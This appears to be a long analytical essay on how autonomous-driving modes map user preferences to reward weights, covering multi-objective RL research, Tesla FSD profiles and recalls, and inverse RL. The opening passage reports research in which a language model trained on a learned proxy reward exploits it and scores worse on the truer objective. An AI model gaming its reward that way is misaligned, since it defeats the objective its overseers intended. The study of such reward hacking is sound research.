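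Together, the two results are good evidence that health and cost compete in this simulator, as the budget model predicts. They cannot show how much a patient cares about each. Most patients presumably care about both, and about things neither formula includes, such as not having to think about insulin all day.

In their other added task, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model on a score learned from human preferences. They used a small scoring model as the proxy and a larger one to stand in for the true objective. Training on the proxy lowered the language model's score under the larger model from 16.37 to 9.16. The larger model was also a proxy, though a better one. They had found that a controller could exploit it too with enough optimisation, so they did not train on it for comparison.

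*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tests a way of learning from human preferences using simulated people, whose preferences come from a formula with some random error. The researchers explain that collecting enough expert judgements would have cost too much. Such a test can show whether a method recovers a known formula, but not whether a person would have noticed something the formula lacks.

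So neither the proxy reward nor the true reward measures passengers' nausea. A controller that would make real passengers sick could receive the same proxy and true rewards as a gentle one, and an experiment of this kind would show no reward hacking.

The results are still worth taking seriously for factors that nobody can measure, because the controller trains on the proxy alone and the researchers calculate the true reward separately. The cars would have blocked the ramp even if the researchers had never written the true formula. But researchers cannot learn from these experiments which unmeasured factors compete with the scored ones, or how much people would mind losing them. For a passenger's comfort, that information has to come from passengers.

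## How a user-selected mode becomes driving behaviour

The simplest way for passengers to supply this information is to select a mode with a button. A mode is a named setting, such as "comfort" or "sport", that stands for a set of weights. The weights determine which driving earns the highest score, and a policy trained on that score produces the steering and braking. Passengers choose only the mode, and the designer makes every other choice about how it becomes driving behaviour.

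### Three modes for one stop

The stopping car loses v/(2a) seconds when it brakes from v = 15 m/s at a deceleration a, and its squared deceleration, summed over the stop, comes to a·v. If a designer penalises that sum with a comfort weight w, the car minimises

v/(2a) + w·a·v.

Braking harder reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

−v/(2a²) + w·v = 0, so a = 1/√(2w).

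Three weights then give three modes:

| Mode | Weight w | Deceleration | Braking starts | Time lost | Summed squared deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 0.5 | 1 m/s² | 112 m before the stop | 7.5 s | 15 |
| Standard | 0.125 | 2 m/s² | 56 m before the stop | 3.75 s | 30 |
| Sport | 0.056 | 3 m/s² | 38 m before the stop | 2.5 s | 45 |

The speed v has dropped out of the formula for a, so each mode brakes equally hard from any speed.

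Equal changes in the weight produce unequal changes in braking, because halving the deceleration takes four times the weight. If a slider moved the weight evenly from 0.5 to 0.056, the car would brake at 1.3 m/s² at the slider's midpoint, still close to comfort mode. Weights below about 0.008 all produce the same stop, because the tyres cannot brake harder than 8 m/s². A designer therefore has to choose modes by looking at the driving they produce rather than at the weights alone.

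No setting lowers the values in both of the last two columns, because their product is always v²/2 = 112.5. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every attribute and better on at least one. *gTLO* (2022) defines the Pareto front as the set of policies that no other policy dominates. In this example, every deceleration up to the tyre limit is on the front, and each is the best choice for some weight. The designer selects a few points on the front, and the button lets the passenger choose among them.

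Multi-objective reinforcement learning applies this idea to policies too complicated to derive with a formula. The reward at each step is a list of numbers, one per attribute, and the weights are applied later. Engineers have connected modes to driving in several ways, which differ mainly in when they apply the weights.

### A separate reward for each mode

The most direct way is to train one policy per mode. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, a passenger speaks a request, and a language model converts it into one of three commands (fast, comfort or stop) and asks the passenger to confirm. The fast and comfort commands each activate a policy trained with its own reward. Both policies also respond to the stop command.

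The fast reward gives up to 3 points per step for driving close to the speed limit, twice as much as the comfort reward, and has no penalty on jerk. It also doubles the bonus for following the car ahead at a typical human distance. Both rewards have the same penalties for collisions, speeding, running red lights and getting too close to a collision, so a passenger can't reduce these penalties by asking for a faster ride.

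The researchers tested each policy in 25 simulated runs on a city road with one lane in each direction. Neither policy caused a collision.

| Average | Fast | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 4.51 m/s | 4.40 m/s |
| Time gap to the car ahead | 3.0 s | 6.4 s |
| Time to collision | 5.6 s | 5.5 s |
| Jerk | not reported | 0.205 m/s³ |

The comfort policy was only 2.5% slower, probably because traffic and red lights limited both policies. The policies differed much more in time gap. The comfort reward doesn't specify a gap of six seconds, but a car that stays further back can brake less often, which keeps jerk low. This side effect may be welcome, since the older passengers in Delft liked generous gaps. The speed plots show a smoother ride in comfort mode, but we can't tell how much smoother without a jerk figure for the fast policy.

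The language model can also misclassify a spoken command before it reaches the policy. In testing, it classified 32 of 33 requests correctly and mistook the other, a request to stop, for a request for comfort. The confirmation question should catch such an error, but it adds a delay when the passenger may be in a hurry to stop.

Separate policies are easy to understand and test. But a passenger who wants something between fast and comfort cannot have it, and every new mode requires another training run.

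### One policy for every weighting

A preference-conditioned policy avoids the extra training runs. The designer gives the policy the weights as an input, along with its observations of the road, and draws new weights at random for each training drive. After training, changing these weights changes the driving at once.

Several recent driving projects take this technique from the Gigaflow simulator. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) used Gigaflow to train a policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres of self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the cars. The weights were randomised so that the cars would drive differently from one another, which makes the policy more robust, and not to let passengers choose how their car drives.

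In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) checked whether the weights changed the driving. They trained policies on a map of Tartu in Estonia, drawing the penalty for collisions at random between 0 and 1. In 49% of collisions between vehicles, at least one vehicle had a collision penalty below 0.1. Cars with a very low penalty for leaving the road did so more often, but raising that penalty above 0.25 made no further difference.

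The same network can drive recklessly or carefully depending on its input, so whoever deploys it has to make the reckless settings unavailable. Sisask and colleagues tested their policies with every penalty set to its maximum. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* fixes the weights at a single "careful-driver" setting during deployment.

A product with modes would offer a few such settings. *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026) picks three, called conservative, moderate and aggressive, from a continuous range. The designer has to write a function that turns a single style number into a whole set of reward settings, so several settings change together. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) similarly points out that Gigaflow's method shifts the design work from shaping the reward to choosing the range of weights.

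### A car with four preferences

Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, built a preference-conditioned policy specifically for users. It drives in the CARLA simulator using front-camera images that the simulator has already divided into categories such as road and vehicle. The policy also receives the car's speed and acceleration, the speed limit, the next point on the route, its own last three actions and the user's weights. It sets the steering and the throttle or brake ten times a second.

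The reward at each step is a list of five numbers:

(core driving, aggressiveness, comfort, speed, efficiency).

Users cannot change the core term, which covers progress, collisions, staying on the road and in lane, and speeding. They set the weights of the other four terms, and these weights add up to 1.

The aggressiveness term rewards the car for accelerating and for turning quickly. This differs from the sport mode in the stopping example, which brakes harder only because it saves time. With the aggressiveness term, the car can increase its reward by accelerating even when it arrives no sooner. Some passengers may want that from a sporty ride, but the designers decided to offer it.

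The comfort term is

1.2 − 0.10·|Δsteering| − 0.05·|Δthrottle| − 0.30·|Δv| − 0.30·|Δa| − 0.03·|jerk|,

where Δ means the change since the previous step, a tenth of a second earlier, v is speed and a is forward acceleration.

In the example of the stopping car, the formula favours gentle braking mostly because a gentler stop keeps the car on the road longer. This calculation adds up the rewards over a drive and ignores the steering and throttle terms. Slowing from 15 m/s to zero subtracts 0.30 × 15 = 4.5 points through the speed term, however hard the car brakes. The acceleration and jerk terms together subtract about 1.2 points per m/s² of peak deceleration, so a stop at 2 m/s² loses about 7 fewer points than a stop at 8 m/s². But the gentler stop also takes 2.8 seconds longer, and the constant adds 1.2 points for each of those 28 extra steps, or about 34 points in total. The constant would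 also reward a car for dawdling, though a penalty in the core term for unnecessary idling discourages the extreme case of standing still.

During training, Surmann and colleagues drew random weights at the start of each drive. The algorithm estimates the future return separately for each part of the reward. To help cover the whole range of preferences, it reuses stored experience with different weights, so that it can learn about many kinds of user from one drive, and it penalises estimates that point in a different direction from the user's weights. Before applying this penalty, it corrects for the difference in scale between the two.

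The weights changed the driving. In a right turn at a T-junction, the car reached about 4.1 m/s with all the weight on speed and averaged around 2 m/s with all of it on comfort. Sideways acceleration was 0.9 m/s² with all the weight on comfort and peaked at 4.2 m/s² with all of it on aggressiveness. On De Winkel and colleagues' scale, which describes short pushes in a simulator, even the comfort setting would rate only "so-so".

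The researchers then ran 480 drives, raising one weight in steps from 0 to 1 while the others varied at random. Average jerk fell as the comfort weight rose, and the difference between weights of 0 and 1 was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Average speed also fell, so slower driving may explain some of the reduction in jerk. More weight on efficiency reduced acceleration without reducing speed, which suggests that the policy had learned more than to slow down whenever a term favouring gentler driving had more weight.

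A further test covered seven routes, ten separately trained policies and 540 combinations of weights. On average, the car completed 57% of its route (± 16) and had a driving score of 42 out of 100 (± 17). The driving score multiplies route completion by penalties for collisions and other violations. Surmann and colleagues call the driving performance robust, which is hard to reconcile with the low route completion. The policy also ignored traffic lights, which the researchers had left out of the task.

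The average angle between the user's weights and the policy's estimates of future reward, reported as "preference alignment", was 11.3°, where zero would mean they point in exactly the same direction. This shows that the estimates follow the weights, but it is weak evidence of how well the car drives. A version with a simpler image network had almost the same angle, 11.33°, but completed only 33% of its routes and had a driving score of 19.

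The researchers also computed how much reward the car earned on the terms the user had weighted. That score and the angle both rely on the formulas used in training, and the experiments had no passengers. The two measures are good evidence that a user can turn the coded comfort term up or down while the car is driving, but they do not show whether anyone would find the result more comfortable.

### A truck that saves energy by not arriving

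*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) trains a similar policy for a 44-tonne electric truck on a simulated three-lane highway. The policy chooses the truck's speed, following distance and lane. Its three objectives are safety, driver cost and energy cost, with no term for the driver's comfort.

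Every reward term is in euros, much as Knox and colleagues proposed, but the terms include only the operator's income and costs. The driver costs €50 an hour and electricity €0.50 per kilowatt-hour. Reaching the end of the three-kilometre stretch earns €4.41. A collision costs €1,000, the part of the damage that the operator's insurance does not cover. With equal weights, the terms therefore add up to the operator's actual profit. Changing the weights makes sense when wages or energy prices change, or when the operator cares about something that these prices leave out.

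The researchers tried 500 weightings, discarded policies that caused collisions and kept those on the Pareto front for the two costs. These are four of the 19 that remained for an empty road:

| Average speed | Energy | Driver | Total | Reaches the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m/s | €0.16 | €2.79 | €2.95 | Never |
| 19.0 m/s | €1.63 | €2.20 | €3.83 | Always |
| 21.2 m/s | €1.76 | €1.98 | €3.74 | Always |
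| 23.0 m/s | €2.35 | €1.80 | €4.15 | Always |

The last three rows show a sensible trade-off, in which a faster truck has higher energy costs and lower driver costs. In the first row, the truck crawls until the simulation ends. Each run stops after 200 steps, which caps the driver's pay at about €2.78 if the truck stays in its lane, so crawling saves energy and adds little to the driver cost.

The safety objective includes the reward for arriving, so an operator who lowers the weight on safety also reduces that reward. With equal weights and no discounting of later rewards, the 21.2 m/s policy earns 4.41 (safety) − 1.98 (driver) − 1.76 (energy) = €0.67, and the crawling policy loses €2.95. With weights of 0.8 on energy, 0.2 on safety and 0 on the driver, the faster policy scores 0.2 × 4.41 − 0.8 × 1.76 = −0.53, and the crawling policy scores higher, at −0.13.

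Traffic made the problem more common. In medium traffic, 11 of the 22 policies on the front failed to arrive in at least one of their five test runs, as did 12 of the 17 in heavy traffic. An "eco" button connected to one of these weightings could leave the truck stranded on the highway.

Surmann and colleagues reduced this danger by keeping progress in the core term. Pathare and colleagues use a fixed rule to block lane changes when there isn't enough room, whatever the weights, but they have no such rule to ensure that the vehicle arrives. A designer who offers modes has to decide which attributes users may trade away, and test the whole range of weights that the buttons can produce.

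### Switching between tested settings

A third approach stores tested sets of weights in a catalogue and switches between them. Zarrouki, Spanakakis and Betz (2024), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control*, used it with a model predictive controller, which does not learn to drive. The controller plans the next few seconds by minimising a weighted cost, carries out the first moment of the plan and plans again. The weights set the penalties for straying from the planned path, speed and heading, for jerk and for rapid steering.

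The researchers searched for good sets of weights in 450 simulated trials. They scored each set on how closely a Volkswagen van followed the ideal line and speed around a racetrack, and rejected sets that made the van exceed the acceleration limits or stray too far from the line. The catalogue had 26 sets, some suited to straights, some to curves and a few to both. A reinforcement-learning agent then looked about three seconds ahead and picked a set every 1.6 seconds.

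After training, the agent achieved a better combination of path and speed accuracy than any single set of weights on the Pareto front. This is possible because the front covers only controllers that keep the same weights for the whole drive. The advantage held on a Las Vegas track that the researchers had not used in the search or training. Even before training, the agent did about as well as weights tuned by an expert, since every set it could pick was already acceptable.

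No user chose anything in this experiment, but a mode button could select from a similar catalogue, so the passenger would get only tested settings. The result also suggests that a mode should not always mean one fixed set of weights. A "comfort" mode might need different weights on a motorway and on a winding road to give the same passenger what they want.

This catalogue would not suit a passenger. The controller's cost function includes jerk, but the search scored only accuracy, so it would choose a lower weight on jerk whenever that helped the van follow the line.

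### Rides that no weighting selects

In the stopping example, some weight selects every point on the front. This isn't always so. Suppose a car has three ways of making a trip, scored out of ten for speed and comfort: a fast ride (10, 0), a balanced ride (4, 4) and a gentle ride (0, 10). None dominates another. With a weight w on speed and 1 − w on comfort, they score

10w, 4 and 10(1 − w).

One of the two extremes always scores at least 5, so a passenger who wanted the balanced ride could not get it at any setting. Moving a slider between speed and comfort would change nothing until it reached the middle, where the ride would switch from one extreme to the other.

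Pathare and colleagues set out to find the policies that win for at least one weighting. A small set that contains a winner for every weighting is called a convex coverage set. The balanced ride is on the Pareto front but outside this set. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives a similar example, in which an agent makes a single choice and some Pareto-optimal options don't win for any weighting.

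But if the car chooses between the fast and the gentle ride by tossing a coin, it averages (5, 5), which beats the balanced ride's (4, 4) on both counts, so the balanced ride is not on the Pareto front once coin tosses are allowed. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that covers policies whose choices depend only on the current situation. The average results these policies can achieve have no gaps of this kind, so some weighting can recover any Pareto-optimal one.

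This reply will satisfy a taxi company that cares about its averages, but it is little help to the passenger, because each trip is either (10, 0) or (0, 10), never the average.

A designer can instead replace the weighted sum with a non-linear utility. One option, Tchebycheff (or Chebyshev) scalarisation, multiplies each attribute's shortfall from an ideal, here (10, 10), by its weight and selects the ride whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With weights of 0.5, that figure is 5 for the fast and gentle rides and 3 for the balanced ride, so the method selects the balanced ride, as it does for any weight on speed between 0.375 and 0.625. Another option is to set a threshold, such as the fastest ride with a comfort of at least 4, which also selects the balanced ride. A threshold may be closer to how passengers think, since "as fast as you can without making me ill" is a natural request.

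The designer must also decide whether to apply the utility to each trip or to the average over many trips. If it is applied to the average, the coin toss has a worst shortfall of only 2.5 and again beats the balanced ride. *gTLO* describes maximising the utility of the expected return as the typical goal in the field. A policy trained that way could still alternate between extremes, so a passenger needs a utility that applies to each trip.

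Non-linear utilities are also harder to learn. Standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which treats the value of a situation as the next reward plus the value of what follows. A weighted sum can be split this way, but a threshold can't, because whether one more hard stop matters depends on how rough the trip has already been. The policy would need a running total of comfort. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a small problem with random outcomes in which a threshold method without such a total settled on a policy that the intended one dominated.

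Tests of these methods give mixed results. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) found that the Chebyshev method reached solutions that weighted sums had missed, but how well it covered the front depended heavily on the task. Many different weights also led to the same solution. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) found that a smoothed version of the Chebyshev method handled gaps like the one above better than weighted sums did, but still had trouble when the front was also broken into separate pieces.

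It is unclear how often this matters in a car. Braking can vary smoothly, and the stopping example has no gap. Gaps are more likely where the car must choose between distinct actions, such as overtaking a tractor or staying behind it.

### What the user cannot change

In all of these constructions, the user decides how much weight to give a comfort term that the designer has defined. The passenger cannot select an attribute that the reward omits, though it can still improve as a side effect. For example, if a passenger chooses comfort and the car brakes at 1 m/s² instead of 3 m/s², the driver behind also benefits.

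A mode can also go wrong when a reward term measures the wrong thing. In de Winkel and colleagues' simulator study, many participants found an acceleration less uncomfortable when its jerk was higher. If some passengers feel the same way on the road, a comfort mode that penalises jerk more heavily could make their ride worse, and they might find sport mode more comfortable.

In training policies on the map of Tartu, Sisask and colleagues apply a comfort penalty only at steps where forward or sideways acceleration exceeds 3 m/s². The policy receives the weight of this penalty as an input, but they do not report how it affected the driving. On a straight road, the car's only options for braking or speeding up are 0, 1.33, 2.67 and 4 m/s², give or take a tenth. Raising the weight can therefore discourage braking at 4 m/s², but it does not favour 1.33 over 2.67, even though 2.67 would count as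 "terrible" on the simulator participants' scale.

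## Driving modes in cars on the road

Tesla has sold cars with selectable driving modes for several years, and recall notices, release notes and owners' complaints document them unusually well. The modes belong to Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Tesla's manuals don't explain how each mode changes the software, so it is unclear whether a mode is a set of weights like those in the previous section.

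### Rolling through stop signs

In 2021, version 10.3 of Tesla's test software, FSD Beta, let drivers choose between profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive. According to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes*, Average and Assertive allowed "rolling stops", in which the car passes a stop sign slowly without halting. Rolling stops are illegal, though many human drivers make them.

Tesla described its rolling-stop function in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which it had to file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The driver had to enable rolling stops in the profile settings. The car would roll through an all-way-stop intersection at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) if every road entering it had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, visibility was good, and the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

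The people in the car gained very little from this. A car that slows from speed v to speed u and then speeds up again, both at a rate a, loses

(v − u)²/(av) seconds

compared with one that never slows down. From 30 mph (13.4 m/s), with a = 2 m/s², a full stop costs 6.7 seconds and a rolling stop at 5.6 mph costs 4.4. The driver saves 2.3 seconds, plus any time the car would have stood still.

Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and then recalled all 53,822 cars that had the software, using an over-the-air update to disable the function. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). Fifteen months without a known crash partly supports his claim, but the function began with a small group of test drivers, and Tesla could count only the crashes it heard about. The safeguards also relied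 on the car's detection. A full stop is most useful when the cameras have missed a pedestrian, because it gives the car and the driver more time to notice them.

After the recall, no profile allowed rolling stops. A year later, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*, the agency told Tesla about possible problems in four kinds of road environment and asked for another recall. That recall covered 362,758 cars. The faults Fortune (2023) listed included incomplete stops and not always following speed limits.

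### From a maximum speed to five profiles

Until late 2025, Tesla drivers had two separate controls over speed. The April 2025 edition of *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the owner's manual, describes three profiles (by then Chill, Standard and Hurry) and a "Max Speed Offset", the percentage by which the car could exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic. At 20%, for example, the car could reach 60 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Drivers could also adjust the maximum speed during a drive with a scroll wheel.

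Tesla explained that the maximum capped the car's speed but did not determine how fast it drove below that cap. A driver who wanted the car to drive with more urgency had to change the profile. The profile therefore set a trade-off, while the maximum, like the thresholds in the previous section, applied regardless of the trade-off.

Version 14, released in October 2025, merged the two controls, so the scroll wheel changed the profile instead of the maximum speed, and more assertive profiles had higher top speeds. It also added a profile called Sloth, which was slower than Chill. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named ‘Sloth’* (2025) reproduces the release notes. Version 14.1.2 added Mad Max, which was faster than Hurry. The Autopian objected that Tesla had programmed Mad Max to be able to break speeding laws, and NHTSA asked Tesla for information about the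 profile.

Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) reports that by January 2026 Tesla had made Sloth the default profile and defined all the profiles in the manual for the first time. The table follows the May 2026 edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*.

| Profile | Speed | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | Under the speed limit | Not described |
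| Chill | Drives in slower lanes | Minimal |
| Standard | "Normal", matching the flow of traffic | Not described |
| Hurry | Faster | More frequent |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | More frequent |

The car also uses posted limits, navigation data, the speed of nearby vehicles and records from other Teslas. Only Sloth's definition mentions the speed limit, and no definition contains a number.

The definitions don't cover braking, cornering or smoothness either. A passenger who wants to arrive quickly but dislikes hard braking has no setting for that, although the slower profiles may be gentler as a side effect. Aregay reports complaints that version 14 stuttered in turns, starting to turn, stopping and then continuing. The definitions give no reason to think another profile would fix this.

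### The argument over a speed cap

In July 2026, Fred Lambert, editor of the electric-vehicle site Electrek, was showing FSD to two people who had never tried it. Within two minutes, a police officer in Quebec pulled him over for driving at 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Lambert writes in *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket* (2026) that the car was in the Standard profile. His video shows that he was not pressing the accelerator, but it does not show the profile.

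Lambert accepts responsibility for the fine, but complains that he used to set an offset of 15 km/h, which would have kept the car at about 65 km/h. He now finds Sloth and Chill too slow and Hurry too fast. In Standard, the car drives at 111 km/h on the motorway, which suits him. Quebec's motorway limit is 100 km/h, so the same profile exceeded the limit by 11% on one road and 56% on another. Some owners use a separate speed cap, but they can change it only while parked and can't set it below 50 mph (80 km/h), so it would not have prevented Lambert's ticket.

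In August, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on AI, wrote on X that a maximum-speed control was an "anti pattern", a programmers' term for a common solution that does more harm than good. Benzinga's *Tesla Is Betting on Smarter FSD Rather Than User Overrides* (2026) carried the remark in its headline. EVANNEX's *Tesla Just Confirmed Max Speed Control Is Not Coming Back to FSD* read the remark as a refusal to restore the setting. EVANNEX also reports that Musk had promised in July that an upcoming version would remember drivers' interventions and learn their preferences.

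Tesla has a reasonable case for presets. The right speed depends on traffic, weather and the road, so a maximum chosen on one street may be wrong on the next. Choosing only a profile is also simpler than choosing a profile and a maximum, particularly for a new owner. Tesla North suggests that starting people in the Sloth profile keeps them from being shocked by the car exceeding the speed limit soon after they switch the system on.

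The dependence on traffic is a good argument against a fixed target speed but a weaker one against a maximum. A car with a maximum of 65 km/h can still drive at 30 in heavy rain. The maximum only stops it from following other cars above 65. Tesla could reply that holding up faster traffic is also dangerous, and Lambert agrees that nobody wants a car doing exactly 50 when everyone else is doing 60. But he could allow for that when setting the maximum.

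Presets are simple only if their names keep the same meaning. After version 14.2.1, Teslarati found that Hurry seemed to stay within 10 mph of the limit on highways and that the gaps between neighbouring profiles had become large. Switching from Mad Max down to the calmer Hurry made the car brake abruptly. Dvldogg05, a member of an owners' forum, writes that each profile's offset seems to change with software updates. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复 FSD 用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满*, describes owners who find Standard too fast and others whose cars have driven below the limit in Mad Max.

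These changes matter more because the driver remains liable. Tesla tells owners in the manual, "You are driving Model S at all times." TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving'* describes an August 2026 case in which Colorado police made the same point after stopping a speeding driver who said that the car had been driving. A driver who has learned how fast Standard goes may get a ticket after the next update without having changed anything.

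TechRadar also notes that rival systems let drivers set the speed. Ordinary cruise control does too, but a Tesla owner must park the car and turn FSD off to use it. The owners have the better argument on the narrow question of whether to offer a speed cap. Tesla could keep the five profiles and let the driver set a maximum for all of them, much as it did before version 14.

### Risks to people outside the car

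A speed cap would give drivers more control without giving any to the people they might hit. Suppose a kilometre at speed v costs the driver c/v in time and kv² in risk to themselves. (The energy of a crash grows with the square of speed, and the risk here is assumed to grow in the same way.) The driver's total cost is lowest where

−c/v² + 2kv = 0, so v³ = c/(2k).

If the drive also imposes a risk of mv² on other people, the speed that is best for everyone together satisfies

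v³ = c/(2(k + m)).

When other people bear as much risk as the driver (m = k), the best speed for everyone is 0.79 times the driver's choice, so a driver who prefers 63 km/h should be doing 50. If other people bear three times as much risk as the driver, a driver who prefers 79 km/h should be doing 50. The gap is smaller if risk rises more steeply with speed. If risk grows with the fourth power of speed, the preferred speed in the first case is 57 km/h instead of 63. Most drivers also care about pedestrians to some extent, which narrows the gap further.

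The driver in this example knows their own preferences perfectly and has a control that follows them exactly. The speed is still too high because the driver's choice omits the risk to others, just as the rewards described earlier omitted comfort. A better control would not correct this, but a speed limit does so crudely by replacing each driver's trade-off with one number for everyone on that road.

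Fines give drivers a reason to respect the limit only as far as the police enforce it. Lambert writes that Quebec's police generally ignore drivers who are 10 to 20 km/h over, a range that includes his old offset of 15. His request is reasonable for someone who has to pay the tickets. But for a person crossing the road, the relevant comparison is between 65 and 50 km/h, and nobody has asked pedestrians about either speed.

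Version 15, which Tesla began releasing to early-access users in November 2026, slows down when it detects a speed camera. According to the release notes in Freedom Bunker's *Tesla Rolls Out “GTA-Style” Reality View For Full Self-Driving* (2026), the driver can cancel this by pressing the accelerator or choosing a faster profile. After two cancellations at the same camera, the car no longer slows there. The feature may make some dangerous places safer, since authorities often put cameras where crashes happen, but it would have little effect if the car already kept to the speed limit.

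Version 15 also monitors the driver's attention less strictly in the faster profiles, as Tesla Mag's *FSD V15* and UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15* report. The release notes give no reason. During a two-second glance away from the road, a car travels 28 metres at 50 km/h and 43 metres at 78 km/h, so the glance is more dangerous at the higher speed. An occupant who picks a fast profile to save time therefore also weakens a safeguard that protects other people.

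Tesla says version 15 improves the rate of critical interventions 25-fold. Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company does not give the starting figure. Even if the improvement is real, one overall figure would not show whether Mad Max mode is as safe for pedestrians as Sloth mode.

### What the user may not choose

A carmaker can safely leave some choices to the occupant because they hardly affect anyone else. Tesla lets owners choose whether FSD parks at the destination or stops at the kerb, and which kind of parking space it looks for. It does not let them turn off the camera that monitors their attention, and since 2022 it has not let them choose rolling stops. Speed and lane changes are harder to classify because the occupant benefits while people outside the car share the risk.

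In June 2026, the Swedish Transport Administration urged the EU to reject FSD until Tesla disabled its ability to speed, according to a Reuters report relayed in Teslarati's *Tesla faces Full Self-Driving pushback in EU over ‘speeding’*. The agency objected to letting automated systems "systematically exceed legal speed limits". Systematic speeding has a wider effect than one person's speeding because a software setting can raise the speed of thousands of cars at once. If the records that Tesla uses to choose speeds include FSD's own driving, fast driving could also help keep the chosen speeds high.

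Teslarati took the Swedish objection as a reason to bring back the maximum-speed setting, because drivers who chose to speed could not blame the car. That would make responsibility clearer, but it would not answer the objection, because drivers could still set their cars to speed.

Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* reports that by October, Tesla had promised that its European cars would drive no more than 10% over the limit. In a 50 km/h zone, that means 55 km/h, 10 km/h less than Lambert wanted and 23 km/h less than he got. Several countries, including Denmark, the Netherlands and Belgium, had given provisional approval, and observers thought an EU vote might come in December. European drivers could still choose a driving style, but could not raise that maximum speed.

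In October 2026, NHTSA was reviewing a petition that accused Tesla's driverless taxis of speeding in active school zones, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026). About 1,000 vehicles were involved. *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (Claims Journal, 2026) called the scrutiny a new hurdle for the company, but the agency had not decided whether to open a full investigation. The petition's evidence included social media videos, which can show that some cars sped but not how often.

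Tesla can answer that a licensed driver using FSD chose the profile, watched the road and could have braked. The Cybercab, one of the vehicles the petition covers, has no steering wheel or pedals. Its passengers may well prefer a faster ride past the school, but they aren't driving and probably wouldn't be fined, so Tesla has good reason to set the speed itself.

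## Learning the objective from user feedback

A driver may find one driving profile too slow and the next too fast. The car can instead learn what each person wants from what they do and say. People can drive the car themselves, choose between two rides, take over when they dislike what the car does, or rate the result. An algorithm must then infer the objective from this feedback, which requires assumptions about how people behave.

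### Inferring weights from how someone drives

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest return under a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make someone's observed behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell introduced the inverse method, according to *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style* (2022), and Abbeel and Ng used it to learn five driving styles on a simulated highway. Kuderer and colleagues later applied it to real motorway driving and obtained different average acceleration and jerk for two users.

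In the stopping example, a car that minimises v/(2a) + w·a·v brakes at a = 1/√(2w). If a person at the wheel brakes at a, the same formula turned round gives their comfort weight:

w = 1/(2a²).

We can infer the weight from how someone brakes, without measuring their comfort or asking about it. Someone who brakes at 2 m/s² has a weight of 0.125, and someone who brakes at 1 m/s² has a weight of 0.5.

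With more attributes, several sets of weights can explain the same driving, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls reward ambiguity. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out the extreme case. If the reward is zero for everything, every policy is optimal, including the person's driving.

The car can get around the ambiguity in the person's weights by matching the person's expected total for each attribute on a list. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the car then earns the same return as the person, whatever the true weights are.

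This guarantee covers only the attributes on the list. Suppose the list contains trip time and deceleration, and the person also gives cyclists plenty of room. A car could match both totals and still pass cyclists much more closely. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that nobody knows in general which attributes to include. They generate candidates automatically, as polynomials of the measured quantities, and keep the useful ones. This may find a missing function of those quantities, but it can't find an attribute that depends on something unmeasured.

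A planner described in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) deals with the ambiguity by assuming that people usually, but not always, choose drives with a low cost. If the possible drives have costs c₁, c₂ and so on, the probability of choosing drive i is

P(i) = e^(−cᵢ) / (e^(−c₁) + e^(−c₂) + …).

The algorithm searches for the weights that make the recorded drives most probable. The table gives the formula's results for three possible stops from 15 m/s.

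| Deceleration | Cost if w = 0.125 | Probability | Probability if every cost is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 9.4 | 9% | 33% |
| 2 m/s² | 7.5 | 59% | 33% |
| 3 m/s² | 8.1 | 32% | 33% |

For a driver who brakes at 2 m/s² six times out of ten, a weight of 0.125 fits much better than a reward of zero.

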